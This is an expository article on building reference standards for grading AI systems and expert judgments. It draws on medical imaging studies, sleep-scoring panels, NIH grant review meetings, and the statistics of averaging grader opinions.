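The first step takes as long as ordinary blind adjudication, and the second adds perhaps a few minutes. Adding one item the graders agreed on for every four they disagreed on would raise the adjudicator's work by a quarter, but would also catch some errors the graders shared. One weakness of the design is that people who have committed to a grade may defend it. The design also doesn't prevent persuasion, but it does record when persuasion changed the grade.

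### A side-by-side comparison of myeloma answers

Seeing both answers is most useful when graders often say the same thing in different ways. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two oncologists separately answered each of 500 questions from the patients' records and gave the same answer to 326. A senior hematologist decided another 143, seeing both answers with their evidence and comments side by side, and could choose either or write a third. The study excluded the other 31, nearly all because both oncologists had abstained.

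Of the 143 answers, 39% were equivalent and 36% differed in ways that would not affect treatment. Only 12 differed in ways that mattered clinically. A blind third answer would often have been just another wording, and someone would still have had to compare all three.

The oncologists worked without seeing any model output, so the AI could not influence their answers. The weakness was that the same hematologist wrote the questions, settled disagreements and later classified the AI's departures from the reference standard, without formal blinding to how the system had performed. The hematologist attributed 11 of the 115 departures to mistakes in the reference standard and judged another 39 acceptable or ambiguous. These judgments may well be right, and a blinded second rater classified the departures fairly similarly (kappa 0.67). But reviewing only the departures can raise the AI's score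 but cannot lower it.

### An expert who sees the AI's answer

An orthodontic study built this one-sided check into its reference standard. McCray, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of DentalMonitoring's artificial intelligence*, tested software for detecting broken braces in photos patients take at home. Three experts judged each set of photos, and the majority decided unless all three differed, in which case they settled it by discussion. Where the software disagreed with the panel, an outside expert saw the photos and both results, and that expert's verdict became the reference standard. Nobody rechecked the cases where the software and the panel agreed.

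In an invented example, the software, the panel and a rival program each judge 1,000 photos and are right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The software and the panel disagree on 180 photos, and the outside expert decides those.

| Reference standard | Software's measured accuracy | Rival's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 82% | 82% |
| Outside expert, always right | 91% | 89% |
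| Outside expert tosses a coin | 91% | 82% |
| Outside expert wrongly sides with the software on a third of its mistakes | 94% | 87% |

Even with a perfect expert, the software's score is slightly too high, because the 10 photos that the software and the panel both got wrong count as correct. An expert who tosses a coin gives the software the same score as a perfect expert would, so a high score is not evidence that the expert judged well. If the expert also leans toward the answer on the screen, the software scores 7 points higher than an equally good rival.

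McCray and colleagues report that the software caught 98.4% of detached brackets and 91.1% of open clips, but they compare it only with the final standard, so it is unclear how often the expert overruled the panel. For clips, 55 of 647 results (8.5%) still counted as errors. If the expert had sided with the software in a third of disputes, the software would originally have differed from the panel on about 83 results (13%). Publishing the software's scores against the panel's own verdicts would show how much the expert's decisions changed them. The expert could also judge a random sample of the cases where the software and the panel agreed, without seeing either result.

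### The original diagnosis as a tiebreaker

The measured error rate can also depend on when the reference is consulted. Wharton, Ranger-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system*, tested whether pathologists diagnose tissue as well on a screen as through a microscope. The same pathologist read each case both ways, more than 30 days apart. Pairs of adjudicators compared each diagnosis with the original one in the patient's record, without knowing which method had produced it, and a third adjudicator broke ties. There were major disagreements with the original in 8.00% of screen readings and 7.39% of microscope readings.

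Wharton and colleagues blamed part of this on long original reports, which were harder to compare with the readers' short diagnoses. Two of them, both Roche employees, then compared the screen and microscope diagnoses directly and found major disagreements in 4.77% of pairs. When they used the original diagnosis to settle only those disagreements, the screen's error rate fell to 2.97%.

Clearer comparisons may explain some of the drop, but the new method also leaves out real errors. If a pathologist made the same mistake on the screen and through the microscope, the two diagnoses matched and the original diagnosis was never used. Such repeated mistakes are quite likely when one person reads both. The method suits testing whether the screen is worse than the microscope, and the gap between them changed little, from 0.61 to 0.74 points. But the 2.97% does not measure how often the diagnoses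 were wrong. An evaluator who consults human experts only when two AI models disagree will likewise miss the mistakes that the models share.

### People who label after seeing a model's label

Evaluators sometimes ask people to check a model's labels instead of writing their own, so every label is informed by the model's. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 online workers, who marked the themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, in quotes from community conversations. Five people labeled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers labeled alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

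People accepted the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. Measured performance also rose significantly when Schroeder and colleagues scored the models against the new labels. Taking the majority label from five people did little to prevent this, because all five had seen the same suggestion.

The workers were no faster with suggestions, although an extra question about the suggestions' quality may have slowed them down. They generally felt more confident. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as people working alone, so those checks would not have revealed a problem.

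These were paid crowd workers on a subjective task, and specialists may be better at resisting a model's suggestions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found that trainee radiologists chose the right management for 84% of breast cases when a model's risk estimate was correct and 67% when it was wrong. Diagnostic accuracy dropped mainly among those early in their training. But even the most experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment followed many wrong suggestions. If a project needs a model's help to label a large dataset, people should label a random sample without it, and the evaluator should score the model only on that sample.

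## Eye scans: majority vote compared with discussion until consensus

High blood sugar can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness. Clinics look for it in photographs of the retina, which experts grade on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. Fragile new vessels grow in the proliferative stage. Patients with moderate disease or worse usually need a referral.

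Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, used such photographs to compare a majority vote among three experts with discussion until all three agree. Most of the researchers worked at Google, which needed a reference standard for an algorithm it was training to grade the photographs.

### What the vote missed

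Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 usable photographs. They then reviewed every photograph on which their grades differed at all, partly on their own schedules and partly face to face, until they agreed. In the resulting consensus, which includes the grades they had shared from the start, 210 photographs were graded moderate or worse. Three general ophthalmologists, who took no part in the discussion, graded the same photographs.

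| Grades | Moderate-or-worse disease found | Weighted kappa with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 74.6% | 0.82 |
| Specialist B | 74.4% | 0.80 |
| Specialist C | 82.1% | 0.91 |
| Majority vote of the three specialists | 88.1% | 0.91 |
| Ophthalmologists, individually | 74.9% to 76.4% | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Majority vote of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 0.87 |

The three specialists' majority vote missed 25 of the 210 photographs (11.9%), grading 22 of them as healthy and 3 as mild. Discussion changed 113 grades and raised 97 of them. The biggest change was in mild disease, which rose from 69 photographs to 125.

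### Missed dots, dust and vague boundaries

The ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus on 193 photographs. A retina specialist went through them and recorded a likely cause for each.

| Likely cause | Photographs | Consensus grade higher | Consensus grade lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 | 63 | 6 |
| Artifact or real lesion? | 39 | 6 | 33 |
| Microaneurysm or hemorrhage? | 30 | 16 | 14 |
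| Extent of the lesions | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Hemorrhage or not? | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 10 | 5 | 5 |

About four fifths of the 193 disputes were over whether a particular spot was there or what it was. A microaneurysm is a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that shows up as a red dot. If it is the only sign of disease, a grader who overlooks it will call a mild case healthy. Artifacts, such as specks of dust or lens flaws, can also look like red dots. The same artifact often appears in many photographs, so the panel could recognize it again once someone had pointed it out. When there are no other signs, whether a spot is a microaneurysm or a small hemorrhage determines whether the case is graded mild or moderate.

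These causes explain the ophthalmologists' errors, but the specialists' errors may have had different causes. The specialist who assigned the causes also assumed the consensus was right, so "missed" means that the panel saw something the ophthalmologists did not.

The panel also found that the official definitions left gaps between grades. For example, they did not make clear whether a photograph with many hemorrhages was moderate or severe. The specialists agreed on narrower definitions within the official ones, which resolved many of the disagreements. The clearest case was macular edema, a swelling at the center of the retina that graders infer from fatty deposits nearby. Some specialists had counted deposits up to two disc diameters from the center (the optic disc is where the nerve leaves the eye), but the protocol allowed only one. The panel adopted the one-diameter limit and rechecked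 every photograph that might show edema.

For retinopathy, the panel reviewed only the photographs its members had graded differently. If all three specialists had graded a photograph as moderate under the looser definition, that grade stood even if the refined definition would have made it severe.

### Testing the consensus

The 88.1% does not by itself show that discussion is better than voting. Krause and colleagues scored the vote against the consensus, so they counted the vote as wrong whenever the panel overruled its own majority, with or without good reason. Even if the specialists had settled each split by picking one of their grades at random, the vote would still have looked worse than the final grades.

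No specialist could be marked wrong on a photograph that all three graded the same way. If the specialists missed cases independently, all three would have missed moderate disease in about three more photographs, and in more than that if they all missed the same faint lesions. As in the orthodontic study, the problem is worse when one of the graders is the system under test. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* tested an algorithm in Thailand's national screening program. Photographs that did not go to adjudication kept the grade on which the algorithm and the local grader agreed.

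The published tables allow a rough check on the discussion. Google's algorithm, which learned mainly from other people's grades, rated 204 of the 210 photographs moderate or worse, so it must have flagged at least 19 of the 25 that the specialists' vote missed. It flagged only 3% of the photographs that the consensus called healthy, so it is very unlikely that many of the 25 were healthy. It is less certain that they were moderate rather than mild, because the algorithm also flagged 60% of the mild photographs, and at that rate it would have flagged about 15 of the 25. The check is also not fully independent, because the developers had used grades from similar discussions to choose the algorithm's settings.

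When Krause and colleagues added more voters by pooling all six graders, the majority found 84.8% of moderate-or-worse disease, less than the three specialists alone. We should expect this if some lesions are so faint that most graders overlook them. Suppose each grader has a 40% chance of noticing a lesion. A majority of three will catch it 35% of the time, and a majority of nine only 27%. But at least one of three graders will notice it 78% of the time, and in a discussion that grader can show it to the others.

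Specialist C's first grades were much closer to the consensus than those of A and B, which matched it no better than the grades of ophthalmologists who took no part in the discussion. C may have been the best grader or the most persuasive one. Comparing each specialist's first grades with the ophthalmologists' grades would give some evidence of which.

### Better labels or a better model

Krause and colleagues report that their algorithm's AUC for moderate-or-worse disease rose from 0.942 to 0.986. Given one photograph with disease that severe and one without, the algorithm ranked the wrong one higher 1.4% of the time, down from 5.8%. Both AUCs use the consensus as the standard, so a change of standard cannot explain the gain. Scoring the same models against the specialists' majority vote shows how the choice of standard affects the AUC.

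| Algorithm | AUC against the vote | AUC against the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Google's earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Full new model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The new model improved on the earlier one by 0.044 when both were scored against the consensus, but the improvement would have been 0.034 against the majority vote. The older models scored lower against the consensus than against the vote, while the new model scored the same against both.

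For detecting mild-or-worse disease, sharper images raised the model's AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when it was scored against the consensus, but only by about 0.01 when it was scored against the majority vote. The size of a microaneurysm probably explains the difference. A microaneurysm could take up one pixel or less in the earlier model's images, which were 299 pixels wide, but covered about seven pixels in images 779 pixels wide. A model that spots a microaneurysm gets no credit if the voters missed it and graded the photograph healthy. A developer who relied on the vote might have decided that sharper images were not worth the extra computation.

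Krause and colleagues also credit discussion with improving the algorithm. They trained it on about 1.7 million photographs with ordinary grades, and used 3,737 with consensus grades to choose settings such as image size. This uses expert time efficiently and may well have helped. But the full model also had more training data and a newer network design, and it was not compared with a version that had the same advantages but used voted grades to choose its settings, so the contribution of the consensus grades to the gain is unknown.

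### Two panels on the same images

A fairer test of discussion is whether separate panels reach the same grades. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) had five panels of three retina specialists grade the same 499 photographs. One panel discussed its disagreements in person. In the other four, members took turns reviewing the disputed photographs in an online tool, and two of these panels also filled in a form about specific features of the image. The online panels' final grades agreed with the in-person panel's at a weighted kappa of 0.92 to 0.96. The panels that used the form reached agreement in fewer rounds.

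Online discussion can evidently replace the meeting, but these kappas slightly overstate the panels' agreement. The weights count a two-step difference four times as much as a one-step difference, so small differences barely lower the kappa. Krause's majority vote and consensus had a weighted kappa of 0.91, even though the vote missed 12% of the moderate-or-worse cases. The unweighted kappa for the same grades is 0.79.

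Measuring how much discussion adds to voting requires comparing panels before and after they talk. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) did this in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, using 1,100 chest X-rays and six findings. Two separate panels of three radiologists read each image. The radiologists first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements anonymously in writing for up to two rounds. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreements. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between two single radiologists, and between the two panels under three rules.

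| Finding | Single radiologist | Majority vote | Present if any of the three saw it | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

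Averaged over the six findings, alpha was 0.37 for single radiologists, 0.52 for majority votes and 0.55 after discussion. So about four fifths of the gain came from having three people read the image and taking a majority vote.

Discussion clearly helped with fractures and edema. Radiologists who had missed a rib fracture quickly accepted it once a colleague pointed it out, and one panel marked every disputed fracture as "present". The other panel had not heard these arguments but largely found fractures on the same X-rays, which is good evidence that the fractures were real. But the panels could have skipped the discussion, because it nearly always ended in "present", and counting a fracture whenever any of the three radiologists saw one gave the same level of agreement.

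The radiologists could all see the haze in the lungs but disagreed on how much of it counted as edema. Discussion brought the two panels closer, but their agreement was still poor, with an alpha of 0.44. For nodules, discussion reduced agreement between the panels because one panel often settled on "hedge", which the analysis counted as "present".

The panels resolved 88% of their disagreements within two rounds. That figure measures agreement within each panel, which can rise without the panels agreeing more with each other. After both panels discussed an X-ray with a possible collapsed lung, one decided that the lung had collapsed and the other decided that it had not.

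Majority voting can also leave more eyes without a grade when the scale is long. In *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (2018), Domalpally, Trane and colleagues graded 129 eyes on a 12-step scale, twice with each of three methods. Majority voting had the highest agreement between runs (weighted kappa), but it left 11% of eyes ungradable, compared with 1.5% for a single reader or for two readers with a senior adjudicator. This is probably because three readers choosing among 12 steps often pick three different ones. If the ungradable eyes were the hardest to grade, leaving them out would also have raised the kappa.

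### Why some disagreements last

The most detailed record of disagreements that discussion fails to settle comes from sleep medicine. Technologists divide a night's recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity into 30-second windows and assign each to one of five sleep stages. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (2019), Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues split 36 experts into 12 panels of three and gave each panel one patient's recording.

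The experts disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 windows (44%). Each member of the panel then reviewed the disputed windows once, in turn, and had to cite a scoring rule for every decision. This left 1,667 windows in dispute and raised full agreement from 56% to 84%. The share of sleep classed as REM, which doctors use to diagnose several disorders, shifted by between −7.5% and +1.4% depending on the recording, which is enough to matter to patients.

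Schaekermann and colleagues then looked for what predicted lasting disagreement. The odds that a disputed window stayed unresolved were 1.8 times as high when panel members had different amounts of experience, and 2.3 times as high when only some of them had viewed the signal through a frequency filter. Differences in the features that the experts cited were much stronger predictors. The odds were roughly 170 times as high when only some members cited slow brain waves, but about one-eighteenth as high when only some cited a major body movement.

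A body movement is either in the recording or not, and a colleague can point to it. Slow waves are harder to agree on because the rules for deep sleep require them to fill at least a fifth of the window. Two experts can see the same waves and measure them differently, as the radiologists did with edema.

The factor of 170, however, overstates how well the citations predict lasting disagreement. An expert who insists on deep sleep has to cite a rule that mentions slow waves, and a colleague who insists on lighter sleep will usually cite one that does not. The difference in citations is therefore partly a result of the lasting disagreement it is meant to predict. Some of the 1,667 windows could also have been settled with more discussion, since each expert had only one review and the first reviewer in each panel had no written arguments to read.

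### How to run a discussion without a meeting

Schaekermann and colleagues began with ordinary meetings, in person and then by video. Participants joked about one another's grading style, and the panel sometimes leaned toward its most dominant members or those who seemed most expert. Meetings were also hard to schedule. But some disputes ended as soon as everyone viewed the images with the same display settings. These experiences led to a written, anonymous procedure much like those of Ali and Duggan. An evaluator of AI outputs could run it with a simple web form.

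1. Three experts grade every item alone, and the software locks their grades.
2. The software selects every item with any difference and sets a random order of reviewers for each round.
3. The first reviewer sees the three current grades under pseudonyms, grades the item again, and writes a reason that cites a rule and points to a specific place in the item.
4. The software emails the next reviewer, who does the same with the earlier comments in view.
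5. The item closes when all three current grades match. If they still differ after a fixed number of reviews, the majority of the latest grades stands and the software marks the item as unresolved.
6. When a discussion produces a clearer rule, the organizer adds it to the rubric, and the panel rechecks every item it could affect, including items on which everyone had agreed.

The last step extends what Krause's panel did for macular edema. A limit of six reviews per item, two from each expert, seems reasonable because that was enough to resolve 88% of the disagreements over chest X-rays. Early testers of the sleep tool sometimes regraded a window without reading their colleagues' comments, so the designers made the comments open automatically.

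The extra work of discussion depends mostly on how often the experts disagree. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues (2020) describe a panel of three specialists who agreed at once on 329 of 499 retina photographs and discussed the other 170. The initial grading took 1,497 readings. If each specialist reviewed each disputed photograph once more, that would add 510 readings, or 34%. The panel allowed up to 15 reviews per photograph, so the actual increase may have been higher. In the sleep study, each expert received $112.50 for about three hours of work, and the total was about $4,050 for more than 10,000 windows.

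The written comments are also useful afterwards. Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues showed ten less specialized eye-care professionals which photographs they had misgraded. Those who also read the specialists' discussions of those photographs understood the correct diagnosis better, and on new photographs they were significantly more accurate for one of four conditions. With only ten participants, this is a modest result. But the researchers could match 72 of the 170 photographs into pairs with the same cause of disagreement and the same final grade, so the same disputes clearly recur, and adding one line to a rubric can prevent several later disagreements.

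### Which disputes over AI answers to discuss

Discussion of AI-written text should help most when one grader has noticed something specific that the others missed. If only one lawyer spots an invalid contract clause, that lawyer loses a majority vote, but in a discussion the lawyer can name the law that makes the clause invalid, and the others can look it up. An evaluator could also skip the discussion and have one person verify every error that any grader reports. This adds a check against false alarms to the any-reader rule that worked for fractures, and a point of law is easier to check than a shadow on an X-ray.

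If the two physicians in the fever example disagreed because the rubric was unclear, and not because one of them skimmed a line, they would be in the same position as the radiologists judging edema. They might agree after discussion, but another pair could agree on the opposite answer.

Discussion is least likely to help when experts weigh the same facts differently, as the TASTE researchers often did. Pointing to a sentence can correct a misreading but is unlikely to change what somebody values. For these items, keeping all the grades or averaging them is usually better.

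Discussion can also change a model's score, because graders find more faults when they point out features that others missed. The number of eye photographs graded moderate or worse rose from 195 under the vote to 210 after discussion. In one of the X-ray panels, positive cases rose by between 8% and 66% for every finding except edema. If an evaluator grades one model's answers by vote and another's by discussion, the second model will probably look worse even if the two are equally good.

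## Grant review panels: anchoring, dominance and when averaging beats discussion

Retina specialists could settle many disagreements by pointing to a red dot, but scientists who disagree about whether to fund a research proposal have no comparable evidence and usually settle the question in a meeting. The best-studied of these meetings are the grant review panels of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Their job resembles grading an AI-written research plan, because both require an overall judgment of quality and neither has an answer that can be looked up.

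### How an NIH panel reaches a score

NIH's *Reviewer Guide* and NIAID's *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a page for applicants from one of NIH's institutes, describe the procedure.

1. At least three panel members each read the application, write a critique and give it a score from 1 (best) to 9 before the meeting.
2. NIH staff average these preliminary scores, and the panel normally discusses only the better half of the applications. Faced with a record number of applications, NIH has cut this to 30–35% in most meetings, as NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) explains.
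3. At the meeting, the assigned reviewers state their scores aloud and explain them, and the rest of the panel asks questions.
4. The assigned reviewers announce their final scores, which may have changed. The lowest and highest of these set a range, and any member who wants to score outside it must say why.
5. Every member marks a score in private. The panel's score is the average multiplied by 10.

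NIH tells panels to aim for "clarity, not consensus", and the private vote protects members from direct pressure. But before voting, everyone has heard the assigned reviewers' scores twice. On a panel of 20 with three assigned reviewers, the other 17 members may not have studied the application closely, and they know which scores they would have to defend. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes each member's score as anchored to the ones the assigned reviewers declare.

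### Four panels, one set of applications

NIH keeps its review meetings confidential, so Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, re-created them. They recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed for NIH, divided them into four panels, and gave the panels overlapping subsets of 25 cancer research applications. Most participants said the meetings closely resembled real ones. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha among the reviewers within a panel and between the average scores of different panels.

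| Scores | Within a panel | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers before the meeting, all 25 applications | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers before the meeting, discussed applications only | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| Assigned reviewers after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| All members after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Agreement within panels rose sharply, but agreement between panels did not rise. An organizer who ran only one panel would have thought the discussion had worked.

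Pier and colleagues conclude that different panels agree less after discussion, citing the fall from 0.23 to −0.05. However, the 0.23 covers all 25 applications, while the −0.05 covers only those that panels discussed. On the discussed applications alone, the panels agreed no better than chance either before or after the meeting.

They also compared the panels' averages for the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed. The gap between the highest and lowest panel grew from 0.7 points before discussion to 1.3 after. Much of this growth probably comes from screening. A panel discussed an application only if its own reviewers had scored it well, and every preliminary average among the discussed applications was 3.3 or better. This narrowed the range of preliminary averages, but the final scores had no such limit. For all 25 applications, the published scores give an average gap of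 1.4 points before any meeting, or about 1.2 after adjusting for the larger number of panels that scored each one. Discussion clearly did not bring the panels closer together, though there is only weak evidence that it drove them apart.

Two panels discussed the application with the pseudonym Molloy and scored it differently, although the assigned reviewers' preliminary scores averaged 3.0 in both. In one panel, the reviewers' average stayed at 3.0 and the panel's score was 30. In the other, all three reviewers announced a final score of 4, and the chair remarked that the concerns they had raised were serious and that 4 was "a very high score". The reviewers then moved to 5 one after another, and the panel's score was 50.

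Pier and colleagues call such remarks *score calibration talk*. They found 71 instances, lasting about half an hour in total. Reviewers explained their own scores in 56 of them and challenged a colleague's score in the other 15. Panels with more challenges also had more score changes (a correlation of 0.98), while explanations of one's own score were barely correlated with changes (0.11). The evidence from four panels is only suggestive, and panels that disagreed more to begin with would probably have had more challenges and more changes anyway.

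The initial grades limited what the meetings could achieve. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, examined 43 reviewers' scores and critiques of 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree on the scores, on the strengths and weaknesses, or on how much a given number of weaknesses should lower a score. A panel can settle that last question in its meeting, but another panel may settle it differently.

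These experiments probably understate how well reviewers can tell good proposals from bad. All 25 applications in the 2017 experiment eventually won funding, nine of them after revision, so the panels were comparing fairly good applications. Alpha is low when items differ little, as with the university assignments that mostly earned a 2 or a 3. Agreement would presumably be higher in a pool that included very weak applications.

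In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) proposed to stop releasing final scores, which it describes as estimates with "imperfect discriminative ability". Applicants and funding officials would see only whether an application was "most competitive" (the top 25%), "competitive" (the next 25%) or not discussed. Reporting coarser grades is more honest about the noise but does not remove it. An application near the 25% line could still fall in either category depending on its panel, just as a Pennsylvania essay near the pass mark could pass with one team and fail with the other.

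### How much a meeting changes

*An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications* (Martin, Kopstein and Janice, 2010) compared scores before and after discussion for 1,395 real applications in 61 NIH panels. At the time, NIH scored applications from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 in tenths. The average preliminary score had a correlation of 0.78 with the final score, and 80% of final scores fell within the range of the assigned reviewers' preliminary scores.

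This effect was larger near the funding line, though it looks small overall. Of the applications with preliminary averages between 1.46 and 1.60, 37% stayed in that band, 34% moved to a better one and 29% moved to a worse one. Martin and colleagues judge that discussion had an important practical effect on 13% of applications, those that finished at 1.75 or better and moved by at least 0.15. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites similar estimates that discussion moves 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

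These figures measure how much a meeting changes scores, but not whether it improves them. Judging that requires another panel. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which both scored the same 65 applications. Discussion did not make the scores more reliable.

*Exploring the potential role of community engagement* isolates the effect of the meeting even better. It compares two panels at a later stage of review that received the same scores and critiques for the same four proposals. The panels discussed similar issues but described the strengths and weaknesses differently, and their scoring decisions differed on all four proposals. One panel had only scientists and the other also included community members, which may account for some of the difference.

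Meetings also take a lot of time. The re-created panels spent about 15 minutes on each application, which is three expert-hours for a panel of 12. *A retrospective analysis of the effect of discussion* found that the length of the discussion had little influence on how much scores changed, and that scores often got worse after discussion. In Martin's data, final scores fell outside the reviewers' range more often on the worse side (12.5%) than on the better side (7.3%).

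Discussion changes little when graders already agree. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* examined a large European grant program in which about three experts score each proposal alone and then agree on a score. The separate scores were close to one another and to the agreed score. An evaluator could run a pilot on 50 or 100 items, compare the average of the first grades with the grades after discussion, and drop the discussion if the two rarely differ.

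### Status, speaking order and shared information

The person who is most senior, most confident or first to speak can sway a discussion more than the evidence does. Essay scoring allows a direct comparison of discussion with simple averaging, because experts can score the essays separately to provide a standard. Johnson, Penny and colleagues (2005) made this comparison for cases where two raters differed, in *Resolving Score Differences in the Rating of Writing Samples*. Discussion could bring the final score closer to the experts' score. But the raters did not always take an equal part in the decision, and with one kind of scoring rubric, one member of a pair tended to prevail.

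If one grader always gives way, the agreed score is only the other grader's opinion. An evaluator can check for this by counting how often each grader's first grade becomes the final one. Suppose two graders disagree on 40 items and one grader's score prevails on 30. If each were equally likely to prevail, a result that lopsided would happen less than once in 300 times. That grader may be better or only more insistent, and having someone else grade the 40 items blind can help show which.

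A group can fail to adopt a correct answer because the person who has it is low in status, even when the answer is easy to check. Torrance (1954), in *Some Consequences of Power Differences on Decision Making*, gave problems to three-man bomber crews of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. Crews failed to adopt the correct answer far more often when the gunner, who had the lowest rank, had it than when the pilot did.

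NIH has safeguards against a dominant reviewer. According to the NIH Center for Scientific Review, staff check before the meeting for a reviewer whose scores or critiques are out of line with the others, and tell the chair and the assigned reviewers. Chairs learn to draw in other members when a discussion is one-sided. The early warning is useful if the outlying reviewer has made a mistake, but riskier if that reviewer has noticed something the others missed, because it invites a change of score before the whole panel has heard the reason. The chair can also be the person with the most influence, as the Molloy application shows.

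Speaking order matters because later speakers learn from earlier ones. Suppose nine graders judge a yes-or-no item, and each alone would be right two times out of three. If they vote simultaneously, the majority is right 86% of the time. If they vote aloud in turn, each grader weighs the earlier votes along with a private opinion. Once one answer leads by two votes, that lead outweighs any single opinion, so everyone who follows should vote the same way, and their votes add no information. The group is then right only 79% of the time, and adding more graders cannot raise that above 80%.

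Economists call this pattern an *information cascade*, and it arises in this example even though nobody is timid or careless. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, produced it with students who guessed in turn which of two urns a ball had come from. Cascades formed in most rounds where they were possible.

Groups also tend to talk about what everyone already knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the facts in that candidate's favor were scattered among the members, fewer than a quarter did, although each group still held all the facts.

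Announcing preferences at the start makes this worse. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions*, found that people who first learned the other members' preferences paid less attention to the information that followed and made poorer decisions. NIH meetings begin this way, with three reviewers announcing their scores. It would be easy to test having reviewers give their reasons first and keep their scores to themselves until the final vote.

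### What averaging gains, and what correlation takes away

Discussion competes with a cheaper procedure, which is to let the graders work alone and average their grades. Suppose each grader's error has variance σ², and any two graders' errors have correlation r. The variance of the average of n grades is then

Var = σ² [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If r is 0, the variance is σ²/n, and each additional grader reduces it. If r is above 0, the variance cannot fall below rσ², however many graders there are. The table gives the variance of the average when σ² is 1.

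| Graders | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.82 |

The average of twelve graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 is slightly less accurate than the average of two who err independently. Suppose five graders start with a correlation of 0.2, and a discussion raises it to 0.6. If each grader's own accuracy stays the same, the error variance of their average rises from 0.36 to 0.68 times that of a single grader, which is higher than for two graders with the original correlation. To break even, the discussion would have to cut each grader's error variance by nearly half.

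Convergence is harmless when graders converge on their average. Suppose three graders have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, and each moves halfway toward the group's mean. The correlation between their errors rises from 0 to 0.5, but each grader's error variance falls by half, so the variance of the average stays at 0.33. Convergence does harm when the graders move toward something else, such as the view of the first or most senior speaker. If one of three equally good graders gets 60% of the weight and the others get 20% each, the variance rises to 0.44. If that grader gets 80% and the others 10% each, it rises to 0.66, which is worse than the 0.50 from averaging two of the three.

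Reviewers can also make similar errors before they meet. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders and found slightly less disagreement between reviewers of the same gender. Most of the effects they found were small. Similar reviewers might disagree less because they share a correct view or because they share a bias, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

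Independent grades of research proposals need to be averaged over many reviewers to be reliable. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists several studies in which the reliability of a single reviewer was about 0.2, though one study found 0.80. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if one reviewer's grade has a reliability of 0.2, the average of three reviewers' grades has a reliability of 0.43, the average of ten has 0.71 and the average of sixteen has 0.80.

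The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, tested averaging on a live funding call. Each of 140 proposals went through the usual panel and separately received about ten reviews from other applicants. The foundation dropped the highest and lowest score for each proposal and averaged the rest. *Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten proposals were selected by average score and eleven by the panel, with three in common, compared with about one expected by chance.

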